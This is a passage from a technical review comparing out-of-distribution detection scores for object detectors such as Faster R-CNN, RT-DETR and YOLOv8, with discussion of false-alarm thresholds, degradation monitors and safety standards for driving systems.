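| RT-DETR, MSP | 94.2 / 21.7 | 62.7 / 79.0 | 84.5 / 58.3 | 76.7 / 67.3 |
| RT-DETR, energy | 68.1 / 97.7 | 50.1 / 96.3 | 70.8 / 92.6 | 62.8 / 96.7 |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | 96.6 / 10.8 | 91.7 / 32.6 | 87.2 / 42.4 | 92.0 / 29.9 |
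| YOLOv8, MSP | 85.2 / 64.0 | 85.1 / 67.4 | 81.4 / 73.7 | 82.0 / 74.4 |
| YOLOv8, energy | 57.0 / 95.2 | 51.6 / 96.1 | 66.1 / 91.3 | 65.6 / 92.4 |

Energy was one of the best scores on Faster R-CNN, where it beat Mahalanobis distance by 17 to 27 points of AUROC. On RT-DETR it was one of the worst, and Mahalanobis distance beat it by 16 to 42 points.

For detectors trained on BDD100K, the results were as follows.

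| Detector and score | COCO farther | OpenImages farther |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, MSP | 80.0 / 77.7 | 81.2 / 76.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, energy | 72.4 / 64.4 | 73.3 / 60.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, Mahalanobis | 89.5 / 48.8 | 89.0 / 51.5 |
| RT-DETR, MSP | 79.4 / 60.9 | 85.1 / 57.2 |
| RT-DETR, energy | 57.9 / 97.4 | 64.4 / 96.2 |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | 99.1 / 5.0 | 99.7 / 1.1 |
| YOLOv8, MSP | 69.4 / 77.1 | 69.4 / 75.4 |
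| YOLOv8, energy | 64.8 / 91.1 | 62.8 / 91.5 |

Here Mahalanobis distance beat energy on Faster R-CNN too, by 16 and 17 points. So changing the training data can reverse which score does better, as changing the detector can. The difference in scenes between driving images and everyday photographs probably helps the distance score.

On RT-DETR, the choice of distance hardly mattered. DDU's AUROC was within a point of Mahalanobis distance's on all six sets. Montoya and colleagues don't give an AUROC for kNN, but its unknown recall was within two points of Mahalanobis distance's throughout. The three scores probably agree this closely because they use the same features.

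The difference also shows up in how many objects the scores flag. RT-DETR drew boxes around roughly 31% of the unknown objects in the near OpenImages photographs. Mahalanobis distance flagged 24.8% of all the unknown objects there, MSP 6.9% and energy none.

Some output-based scores changed as much between detectors as the distances did. With Faster R-CNN, GEN had an AUROC of 83% to 87% on the four PASCAL-VOC sets, higher than energy on each. With RT-DETR, its AUROC was only 53% to 76%. Montoya and colleagues conclude that current scores often rely on properties of a particular architecture or dataset rather than on a general principle of OOD detection.

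### Why did energy do so much worse than MSP?

On RT-DETR, energy trailed MSP by 13 to 26 points on the PASCAL-VOC sets. This is surprising because, in a detector with sigmoid outputs, the energy score is usually close to the largest logit and should rank objects in nearly the same order as the highest sigmoid probability.

The likely reason is that Montoya and colleagues use "MSP" differently. They define it as a softmax over the class logits and give no separate formula for sigmoid detectors. A softmax score depends on how far the top logit is above the others, so it can be high even when the top logit is low.

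Suppose a detector has 20 classes. It gives a distant car a logit of −1 for "car" and −9 for each other class. It gives a zebra a logit of 0 for "horse" and −3 for each other class.

| Score | Distant car | Zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sigmoid probability | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Energy | −0.99 | 0.67 |
| Softmax over the same logits | 0.994 | 0.51 |

The zebra and the car both pass RT-DETR's confidence threshold of 0.25. Energy and the highest sigmoid probability wrongly rank the zebra as more familiar than the car. Softmax ranks them correctly because the zebra's other logits are also fairly high, which lowers its top softmax probability.

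This explanation is a conjecture, since Montoya and colleagues don't publish the logits. If it is right, the good MSP results on RT-DETR don't apply to the confidence the detector displays beside each box, and flagging boxes with low displayed confidence would work about as poorly as energy did. None of these three studies tested joint energy, the version of the energy score designed for sigmoid outputs.

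### Why does Mahalanobis distance work on one transformer and not the other?

Deformable DETR and RT-DETR differ in many ways, and nobody has tested each difference separately. Some explanations can still be checked against the published results.

**Test images.** The two studies used different OOD images. On Faster R-CNN, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55% to 59% on the older PASCAL-VOC test and 60% to 65% on the newer one. This difference is too small to explain a gap of around 40 points.

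Both transformers are trained with sigmoid outputs, so the output type can't explain any difference between their results. It might help explain why kNN does worse on Deformable DETR than on Faster R-CNN, but this is a conjecture, because those two detectors also differ in how they process features. A fair test would train the same detector with each type of output.

Irregular feature clusters are at most part of the problem. They don't suit Mahalanobis distance, but they shouldn't harm kNN, which still accepted 92% of OOD detections on COCO. Many unknown objects must therefore lie about as close to the training vectors as known objects do.

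Lee and colleagues' version of Mahalanobis distance scales each vector to length one and shrinks the covariance. It outperformed the standard version on what appear to be the same decoder features, the ones just before Deformable DETR's class outputs. On BDD100K, AUROC rose from 79.9% to 93.0% with COCO and from 83.4% to 95.6% with OpenImages. On PASCAL-VOC, it rose from 50.4% to 56.2% and from 49.1% to 59.0%. The same changes moved the Faster R-CNN results by about two points at most. Normalisation and shrinkage can therefore improve detection greatly on a transformer, but AUROC for the PASCAL-VOC detector stayed below 60%.

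Lee and colleagues report that SIREN's tests on Deformable DETR count every pair of query and class with a sigmoid output above a confidence threshold of 0.1. One query can count twice if it scores above 0.1 for both "horse" and "cow". With a lower threshold, more boxes on background in the PASCAL-VOC photographs count as known objects, which makes the comparison less clear. The threshold may contribute, but it can't be the whole cause, because PLUM reached 90.7% and 95.1% on Deformable DETR with the same threshold.

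Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the layer by computing the same distance on two sets of features from Deformable DETR. The table gives AUROC averaged over COCO and OpenImages.

| Features | VOC, one ranking | VOC, size and edge groups | BDD100K, one ranking | BDD100K, size and edge groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last backbone stage | 80.4 | 92.9 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| Decoder | 57.6 | 48.8 | 94.3 | 87.6 |

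On PASCAL-VOC, the backbone features were 23 points better with one ranking and 44 points better with groups. These gaps are the best evidence that the decoder in that detector loses or obscures information about unknown objects.

RT-DETR shows the opposite pattern. Montoya and colleagues also tested LaRD ("latent representation density"), which crops an earlier layer to each box and then applies a distance or density score. On RT-DETR, LaRD used the first encoder module, and its AUROC on the PASCAL-VOC sets was 4 to 14 points lower than that of Mahalanobis distance on the final features. Later features are therefore not always worse, and the choice of layer can't explain the conflict unless the detectors also differ in some other way.

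**Pretraining.** The most plausible such difference is what the networks had learned before training on PASCAL-VOC. Du and colleagues started from a backbone trained on ImageNet with DINO, a method that doesn't use class labels. Montoya and colleagues started from a complete RT-DETR already trained on COCO's 80 classes. They fine-tuned it with a low learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00002, and a tenth of that for the backbone, so it probably kept much of what it had learned from COCO.

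The overlap may extend to individual photographs. Montoya and colleagues drew candidates from COCO's training images to enlarge the near and far sets, so RT-DETR had probably already trained on some of these "unknown" objects with their correct labels.

On RT-DETR, the AUROC of MSP fell by 32 points between the near COCO photographs and the near OpenImages ones. It fell by 3 points on Faster R-CNN and hardly changed on YOLOv8. This further suggests that RT-DETR had an advantage on COCO that the other detectors lacked.

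Pretraining on the same objects can't be the full explanation, because Mahalanobis distance still reached 91.7% on the near OpenImages set, which includes animals that aren't COCO classes, such as foxes, otters and hedgehogs. But a network that has learned to distinguish 80 classes may also have learned features that help with other animals. This would fit Lee and colleagues' argument that layers trained for a task keep only what the task requires, since RT-DETR's final layers were once trained to distinguish zebras from horses and those of the PASCAL-VOC Deformable DETR were not.

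The pretraining explanation therefore remains a conjecture, though a well-supported one. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning two RT-DETRs on PASCAL-VOC, one pretrained on COCO and one not.

### Two verdicts on kNN from the same detector

The studies' results also conflict for kNN on Faster R-CNN with PASCAL-VOC. kNN beat energy in Du and colleagues' results, but in Montoya and colleagues' results it flagged only 5.0% of near COCO objects, a fifth as many as energy did.

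Architecture can't explain why Montoya and colleagues' results differ from those of Lee and colleagues, who found kNN and energy scores about equal on PASCAL-VOC. Both studies used the Faster R-CNN detectors published with VOS, so the weights, training loss and pretraining were also the same.

Different metrics don't explain it either. Unknown recall and FPR95 are both measured at a threshold that accepts 95% of known detections. At that threshold, Du and colleagues' kNN rejected 47% of COCO detections and energy rejected 43%.

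kNN flagged very few boxes. Dividing recall by precision gives about 6 flagged boxes for every 100 labelled unknown objects with kNN, and about 33 with energy. Boxes that don't match a labelled object count towards FPR95 but not towards recall. If kNN had mostly flagged these, its unknown precision would have been low, but it was 77%, almost the same as energy's 76%.

The low recall for kNN may reflect how the thresholds were set. The same calculation for MSP gives about 16 flagged boxes, half as many as energy. But in Montoya and colleagues' FPR95 results, MSP rejected 12% of the OOD detections and energy 55%, so MSP should have flagged about a fifth as many. Since both scores cover the same detections, this mismatch suggests that the two sets of results used different thresholds or different boxes. If the recall threshold for kNN was too lenient, its low recall would be weak evidence of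 how well it ranks objects.

The choice of k and of the stored vectors could also have contributed. The features matter too, because kNN's recall on near COCO objects rose to 12.2% on the VOS-trained Faster R-CNN, though this was still only about half of the energy score's 24.6%. None of these causes has been confirmed, but the conflict does show that two implementations of kNN on the same detector can differ as much as two architectures.

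### YOLOv8 has no obvious feature vector

Montoya and colleagues say they couldn't link a set of features to a particular YOLOv8 detection, because the network has no final fully connected layer. Engineers could take the values at the grid position that produced the box, but vectors from grids of different resolutions may not be comparable.

Cropping a layer to the predicted box, as LaRD does, avoids the problem. With the PASCAL-VOC YOLOv8 detector, LaRD had an AUROC of 78.6% on near COCO objects and 71.4% on near OpenImages objects, compared with about 85% for MSP on both. On far objects, the two were within about a point of each other, so confidence did at least as well as features on this detector. LaRD's figures for the other detectors are also somewhat inflated, because Montoya and colleagues report the best of three density and distance formulas.

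The BDD100K results are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. The text says that only MSP, GEN and energy could run on YOLOv8. But the AUROC table lists 98.2% on COCO and 99.6% on OpenImages for Mahalanobis distance, and its row for LaRD is blank. The table of unknown recall has a row for LaRD and none for Mahalanobis distance.

The AUROC row probably reports LaRD's results under the wrong name. LaRD can use the Mahalanobis formula, and its recall results fit the very high AUROC. It flagged 4.8% of unknown objects in the COCO photographs and misnamed only 0.1%, so it caught nearly every unknown object that the detector drew a box around. Montoya and colleagues have posted only one version of the preprint, in June 2025, so no later version confirms or corrects the name.

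If the row is LaRD, a feature-based score beat MSP on YOLOv8 by about 30 points on driving scenes but lost to it or roughly tied on everyday photographs. The pattern is similar on Faster R-CNN, where distance scores also do much better with BDD100K.

### Backbone features carry over better

PLUM is the distance score with the most consistent results across detectors. It uses the last backbone stage in both Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR.

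| Training data | OOD data | Faster R-CNN AUROC | Deformable DETR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | COCO | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| BDD100K | COCO | 95.1 | 93.0 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 97.5 | 95.8 |

The largest difference is about two points. But both detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone, which is a CNN. PLUM therefore uses convolutional features even with the detection transformer, so these results don't show that PLUM would work on a transformer backbone.

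SAFE has the same limitation, because Wilson and colleagues chose convolutional layers for it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, SAFE also carried over to Deformable DETR, with AUROCs of 77.3% and 97.5% on PASCAL-VOC. The higher figure is hard to trust because SAFE tends to recognise the source of an image on Faster R-CNN.

PLUM's grouping by size and edge contact helped less consistently than its choice of layer. Grouping raised Deformable DETR's average AUROC from 80.4% to 92.9% on PASCAL-VOC but lowered it from 95.8% to 94.4% on BDD100K. Lee and colleagues traced the drop to differences in how often detections touched the image border. Only 2.7% of known detections did, compared with 32% of COCO detections and 34% of OpenImages detections. Border contact alone would give an AUROC of about 65%. Ranking all detections together benefits from this difference between datasets, and grouping removes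 that benefit, so 94.4% is probably the better guide to how well the score recognises objects.

### What image classifiers add

Image classification is a way to test transformer features without the complications of bounding boxes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on CNNs and on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The known images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They used CLIP's image and text vectors to sort the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups.

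Unlike AUROC, their metrics also count wrong labels on known images. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and accepts the five with the highest scores, one of which is wrong. The risk among accepted predictions is one in five, or 20%. The share of all predictions that are both accepted and wrong is one in ten, or 10%. Across all thresholds, AURC summarizes the first quantity and AUGRC summarizes the second. Lower is better for both.

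For catching wrong labels on known images, scores based on class probabilities, such as MSP and GEN, did best on both types of network. As the OOD images became less like the training data, the results diverged:

- On CNNs, the leading scores used the geometry of the features, such as nearest neighbours, distance to the boundaries between classes, or similarity to a typical member of the class.
- On the vision transformer, two other scores were consistently competitive. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients, which measure how strongly a change in the network's weights would affect a loss. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how much of a feature vector is lost when it is rebuilt from the main patterns in the training features.

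Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned features largely determine which score works. This agrees with the detector results, where changing the features raised the performance of Mahalanobis distance from chance to above 90%. Geometric scores led on the CNNs here, which also counts against a simple rule that distance scores suit transformers and confidence scores suit CNNs.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained the CNNs from scratch but fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on other images, so differences between the two could come from the architecture or the pretraining. The comparison between Deformable DETR and RT-DETR has the same weakness.

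They examined neural collapse, a pattern in which each class's features shrink towards the class mean late in training and the means spread out evenly. They use it to explain when scores based on prototypes or class boundaries do best on images very different from the training data. Measuring the same pattern in Deformable DETR and RT-DETR, before and after fine-tuning on PASCAL-VOC, could show whether RT-DETR's advantage comes from compact, well-separated classes or from what it learned from COCO.

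## What does it take to rely on such a score in a deployed system?

AUROC summarizes a score's performance over all thresholds, but a deployed system has to use one. The usual research threshold, which accepts 95% of known detections, is a poor choice for a moving vehicle because the other 5% become false alarms.

### False alarms at a 95% threshold

If a car's camera takes 10 frames a second and its detector finds 12 known objects in each frame, the detector makes 120 known detections a second. A threshold that accepts 95% of known objects then produces 6 false alarms a second, or 21,600 an hour. Twelve objects isn't many for a street scene; Lee and colleagues' Faster R-CNN averaged about 20 detections per image on the BDD100K validation set.

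The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate of OOD detections. If one detection in 1,000 is OOD, then 100,000 detections include 100 OOD ones. With an FPR95 of 50%, 50 of these raise an alarm, along with 4,995 known detections, so only about 1% of the alarms are correct. A much better score, with an FPR95 of 1%, would catch 99 of the 100, but there would still be 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

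A stricter limit on false alarms makes each alarm more believable, but the system then misses more unknown objects. We can't calculate how many more from FPR95 alone, because that depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of known and OOD detections follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Known detections accepted | False alarms per hour | FPR95 of 50%: OOD caught / alarms right | FPR95 of 1%: OOD caught / alarms right |
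|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21,600 | 50% / 1% | 99% / 2% |
| 99% | 4,320 | 25% / 2% | 95% / 9% |
| 99.9% | 432 | 7% / 7% | 81% / 45% |
| 99.99% | 43 | 2% / 16% | 60% / 86% |

At the 99.9% threshold, the weaker score catches only 7% of the OOD detections, while the better one catches 81%, and nearly half of its alarms are right. A better score therefore makes alarms far more likely to be right, but only at a stricter threshold than researchers usually report.

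Such thresholds are hard to set accurately. Lee and colleagues' PASCAL-VOC test had 17,155 known detections, and 0.01% of that is fewer than two. On BDD100K, 0.01% of the 206,339 detections is still only about 21. With so few, a handful of unlabelled unknown objects could move the threshold a long way.

With video, the system could also reduce false alarms by responding only when the same object raises an alarm in three consecutive frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a known car in view for three seconds would trigger a response about 0.3% of the time with the 95% threshold. An unknown object that the score flags in half of all frames would trigger one about 91% of the time. But a car that looks odd in one frame usually looks odd in the next, so the real benefit would be smaller.

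### Choosing a response

The safe fallback mode that Nitsch and colleagues call for could mean anything from saving an image to stopping the car. Let p be the share of alarms that are right, B the benefit of responding to a real unknown object and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. A response is worthwhile if

p·B > (1 − p)·C

For alarms to do more good than harm, the benefit of a correct alarm must be more than 99 times the harm of a false one if 1% of alarms are correct, but only about 1.2 times if 45% are.

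Logging a false alarm does little harm, so logging passes this test even at 1%. A reviewer would have to check about 100 saved detections to find one unknown object, which may be acceptable for collecting new training data. The car could also keep the box but ignore the class name. Its planning software would then avoid the loose horse without predicting that it will move like a cyclist. A false alarm would make predictions about a real cyclist less accurate, but the software would still have the cyclist's location.

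Slowing down is riskier, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Handing over to a driver requires even fewer false alarms. There would be a false alarm about every 8 seconds at the 99.9% threshold and every 83 seconds at 99.99%, so drivers would soon ignore them. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (Blei, Jourdan and Gählert, 2022) points out that handover may not be possible at all on a small drone.

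These differences suggest using several thresholds, with a lenient one for logging and a much stricter one for braking.

### Rejecting a whole image

A system can also accept or reject a whole image. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, prefer this because the line between an OOD object and background is unclear unless every pixel in the training data has a label. They want the detector to flag unfamiliar scenes for human intervention.

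The method uses only the detector's confidence scores. A detection with confidence p has uncertainty 1 − p, and the uncertainty of the image is the average of the three lowest values among its detections. A high average means that even the most confident detections have low confidence.

Oksuz and colleagues tested this on 45,000 images containing known classes and 110,000 containing none. AUROC was 94% to 95% for four detectors trained on COCO, including Deformable DETR, and 97% to 98% for two trained on driving images. Averaging over all detections lowered AUROC to between 84% and 92%. The detectors can return up to 100 boxes for an image with a few objects, and most of the extra boxes are noise.

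The OOD images included very easy ones, such as close-ups of house numbers, for which AUROC was about 99% or higher. On everyday photographs of unfamiliar objects, the COCO detectors reached only 84% to 86%. The driving detectors reached 95% on the same photographs, though the change of scene may partly explain this.

These tests also leave out the case that matters most on a road, where known and unknown objects appear together. Suppose an image contains two cars and a pedestrian, detected with confidences of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, and a horse labelled "rider" with 0.60. The average uncertainty of the top three detections is 0.03, so the system accepts the image, and the horse's low confidence doesn't affect the decision. An empty road has no objects to detect with high confidence, so the method might reject an ordinary image of one.

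Rejecting a frame whenever any box in it raises an alarm would discard many ordinary frames. If each frame contains 12 known objects, and each object has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the system would reject 46% of ordinary frames. A score computed directly for the whole image, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary frames, would reject 5% of them, or one every two seconds at 10 frames per second.

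Oksuz and colleagues also had to choose a threshold without any OOD images. They took validation images of known classes, blanked out the pixels inside every labelled box, leaving the background, and chose the threshold that best separated these images from the originals. For Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, this raised balanced accuracy from 83.2% with the usual 95% rule to 87.7%. Their balanced accuracy is a harmonic mean, which heavily penalizes a threshold that accepts or rejects almost everything.

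The paper concludes that detectors are inherently strong at OOD detection. It compares confidence with entropy and another class-based measure of uncertainty, and with the predicted uncertainty of box positions, but it doesn't test distance scores. It therefore provides no evidence that confidence is better than distance for rejecting images.

### Blur, noise and bad weather

The same approach worked much less well on degraded images in a later test. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) added blur, noise and other corruptions to COCO images at five levels of severity and tested whether different monitors could separate the degraded images from the clean ones. The best of the scores based on the three most certain detections had an AUROC of 55% at the mildest level and 78% at the most severe.

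This is consistent with the earlier result. Oksuz and colleagues' OOD images contained no known objects, which makes a detector's confidence low. A blurred street still contains cars, and the detector may remain confident about the nearest ones.

Becker and colleagues' own monitor measures distance in a feature space trained to represent image quality. It works as follows:

1. Take features from several layers of the detector's backbone and combine them into one short vector of length one.
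2. Apply the same sequence of degradations, such as blur followed by compression, to two different images. Train the added layers to place the two vectors close together.
3. Push apart the vectors of images with different degradations. The training also includes copies of the degraded images that have lost further detail through shrinking and resizing, so the network has to learn fine differences.
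4. Average the vectors of clean training images to get a prototype μ.
5. At test time, compute 1 − z·μ, where z is the new image's vector. A larger distance means a more degraded image.

SIREN uses similar components but groups vectors by object class. With this monitor, clean photographs of a dog and a bus should have similar vectors, while a clean and a blurred photograph of the same bus should not. In the main version, the monitor runs alongside the detector and doesn't change its detections.

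The table gives AUROC for separating clean from degraded images. All the monitors in it except the confidence-based one used YOLOv10 features.

| Monitor | Mildest level | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the top-three detection scores | 54.7% | 77.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.9% | 74.6% |
| kNN | 65.9% | 78.9% |
| ViM | 63.3% | 75.2% |
| Degradation monitor | 88.6% | 97.1% |

The degradation monitor had an advantage because it had trained on artificially degraded images, although not with exactly the same corruptions. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because ARNIQA, an image-quality network that also learned from degraded images, reached 73.6% and 85.7% when Becker and colleagues measured distances between its vectors.

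A kNN threshold set in clear weather may not keep its false-alarm rate in fog. If we again assume two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images would reject about 14% of the mildly degraded ones and 31% of the most degraded. The objects in these images haven't changed, so these rejections are false alarms for a system looking for unknown objects. The figures apply to whole images, and the effect on individual boxes could be larger or smaller.

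The degradation monitor detected real-world bad weather less reliably than most artificial corruptions. Becker and colleagues tested it on driving images from three datasets, and its AUROC ranged from 64% to 97%. On one dataset, Seeing Through Fog, its AUROC was 77% for dense fog, 79% for heavy rain and 69% for heavy snow. Adding artificial weather to the training images raised these figures to 82%, 87% and 72%.

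An alarm from this monitor calls for a different response than an alarm about an unknown object does. The system could take another picture, try to clean up the image or switch to a model that works better in those conditions. Becker and colleagues warn that the distance doesn't predict whether a detection is wrong, since the detector may still find everything in a degraded image or fail in a clean one. The threshold may also need recalibrating when the camera changes.

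### Training the detector not to draw the box

He and colleagues instead fine-tune the detector to stop it from boxing unfamiliar objects. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of their study, tests this fine-tuning on three kinds of detector.

The detector is trained for 20 more epochs on the original images and about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them. A language model suggests categories for these objects. The detector is trained to treat everything in the added photographs as background. Wu and colleagues hope that a detector that learns to reject objects similar to its classes will also reject less similar ones.

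They counted the boxes each detector drew on their near and far test sets combined. They also tried a kNN filter, both alone and with the fine-tuning.

| Detector and training data | Original | kNN filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 | 91% |
| YOLOv10, PASCAL-VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 | 86% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 | 91% |
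| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 | 72% |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 | 82% |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL-VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 | 78% |

The 91% reduction that the abstract highlights for YOLO on BDD100K requires both fine-tuning and the kNN filter. Fine-tuning alone achieved 84%, and the filter alone achieved 46%. The counts are safer to rely on than the paper's FPR95 results, which are identical for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR on BDD100K and probably include a copying error.

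Fine-tuning lowered YOLOv10's mAP on BDD100K by about one percentage point. Faster R-CNN also needed a change to its output rule, which now discards a box if "background" has the highest probability. On BDD100K, that change alone lowered mAP only from 26.4% to 25.2%, but recall fell from 71.6% to 63.9%. Wu and colleagues emphasize that precision rose by more than recall fell, but the lost detections may matter more in driving. One of their examples of a discarded box contains a distant, partly hidden car.

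The method can also target a specific mistake. The BDD100K detector drew more than 1,000 "pedestrian" boxes on a set of horse photographs, and fine-tuning it on 100 other horse photographs cut this to about 300. In a separate test, 64 examples removed more than 60% of the false detections and 200 removed more than 80%. Logged alarms could supply such examples once a fleet has encountered the same unfamiliar object often enough.

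### When an unknown obstacle has no box

If a horse is standing in the lane, the false label "pedestrian" may still make the car brake. After successful fine-tuning, the detector gives the horse no label or box, so planning software that relies only on this detector would treat the lane as empty. By Wu and colleagues' test, this is an improvement, but they don't measure whether the car could still detect the horse in some other way.

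Suppressing the box makes more sense if another sensor can still detect the object. Lidar, for example, can detect an object in the lane without classifying it, and a false "pedestrian" label from the camera then adds little except a wrong prediction of how the object will move. Without such a sensor, suppressing the box could reduce the error count while making the vehicle more dangerous.

Blei and colleagues have the opposite goal, because a drone has to avoid a hot-air balloon whatever its shape. They train the detector to keep the box but make its class probabilities less certain, by adding this term to the usual loss:

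margin entropy loss = max(m + H_known − H_OOD, 0)

H_known and H_OOD are the average entropies for known and OOD objects in training. The loss is zero once H_OOD exceeds H_known by at least the margin m. After training, two confidence thresholds divide the detections into three groups. Detections below the lower threshold count as background, those above the upper one as known objects, and those in between as unknown objects that the drone should still avoid.

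The test was small and used computer-rendered objects pasted into real aerial images. The detector trained on five 3D models of OOD objects and had to recognize three others. After training, it confused unknown and known objects about eight times for every ten unknown objects it identified correctly, compared with about 44 times before. Confusions with background were still common, at about 13 for every ten correct identifications. Since all the unknown objects were renderings, the detector may have partly learned to recognize rendering.

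Even without fine-tuning, Faster R-CNN drew boxes around only about 5% of the unknown objects in FindMeIfYouCan's farther test. If an OOD score flags half of those, the system responds to about 2.5% of all the unknown objects. With the stricter 99.9% threshold and the weaker score from the first table, the share falls below 0.4%.

### Predicting missed pedestrians

A monitor that predicts from the whole image whether the detector has missed something doesn't need a bounding box. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents one that predicts when YOLOv8 has failed to detect a person. The monitor combines YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network.

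1. Run the image through both networks, neither of which changes during training.
2. Combine YOLOv8's features from three resolutions, then use attention layers to relate them to DINO's description of the image.
3. Convert the combined features and DINO's description into two vectors of 64 numbers each.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between them. A high value means that the detector has probably found everyone, and a low value raises an alarm.

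The training labels come from running YOLOv8 on COCO images of people. An image is labelled safe if the detector finds every labelled person and unsafe if it misses at least one. The alarm threshold is a cosine of 0.843. Two random vectors of 64 numbers have a cosine close to zero, so Zimmermann and colleagues expect a meaningless input to raise an alarm by default.

They set the threshold so that 5% of safe images would raise a false alarm, then measured the share of people in the accepted images that YOLOv8 found.

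| Monitor | COCO | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unusual image types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| kNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

kNN barely helped on COCO, and its AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 54%, close to chance. Detectors often miss people who are small or partly hidden, and an image containing them can look perfectly familiar. So distance from the training data can be a poor guide to whether the detector has made a mistake. The comparison favours the new monitor, which had learned from examples of both safe and unsafe images, while kNN used only safe ones. But a classifier trained with the same labels on DINO's features alone reached only 69.1%.

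The increase from 64.3% to 84.5% comes from the monitor rejecting images in which the detector is likely to have missed someone, not from the detector finding more people. YOLOv8 found about 6,930 of the 10,777 people in the test set, so the accepted images, where it found 84.5% of the people, can contain at most about 8,200. At least 24% of the people were therefore in rejected images, and a vehicle would need another way to handle those images.

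The benefit was also much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather. The paper's conclusion gives recall as 85% on "both ID data and novel visual domains", but in its results recall averages 34.2% on the novel domains. kNN did better on sketches and handmade objects. The monitor was trained only on missed people, so these results give no evidence that it would warn about a mattress.

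### Speed, safety standards and road tests

At 10 frames a second, the detector, the monitor and the planning software have 100 milliseconds for each frame if they run one after another. Wu and colleagues measured their kNN filter at about 3,376 detections a second, or 0.30 milliseconds each, with 4 MB of extra memory. Scoring 12 boxes one by one would take under 4 milliseconds. RUNA's use of CLIP took 84 milliseconds for one image. Neither fine-tuning nor Blei and colleagues' loss adds computation in use. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor has to run DINO on every image it checks. They say this adds significant overhead, though they didn't measure it, and they suggest checking only every few frames.

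A fast monitor with a good AUROC is not enough to meet safety standards. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken but a sensor or algorithm can't handle the situation. Developers must search for such situations, including ones they hadn't anticipated, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their data and the argument that they are safe enough. An OOD monitor could support that argument, but the developer would also have to show how often unknown objects occur on the intended roads, how many trigger an alarm and whether the vehicle responds in time.

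The experiments in this section don't answer those questions. They all use stored images, and the only real road hazards in them are the rain, snow and fog in Becker and colleagues' driving data. Wu and colleagues' horses come from ordinary photographs, and Blei and colleagues' unknown objects are renderings. None of the studies measures what a vehicle or drone does after an alarm, so they provide no field evidence that an OOD score prevents accidents.

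They provide no evidence about deliberate attacks either. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that someone could alter an image to fool both YOLOv8 and DINO, but they didn't test this. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker may not need to alter any pixels, since an ordinary unfamiliar object can produce a confident false detection. An attacker could also try many objects and use one that the monitor misses, so an average catch rate of 81% would offer little protection. An attacker who wanted to stop the car could instead look for a harmless object that always raises an alarm.
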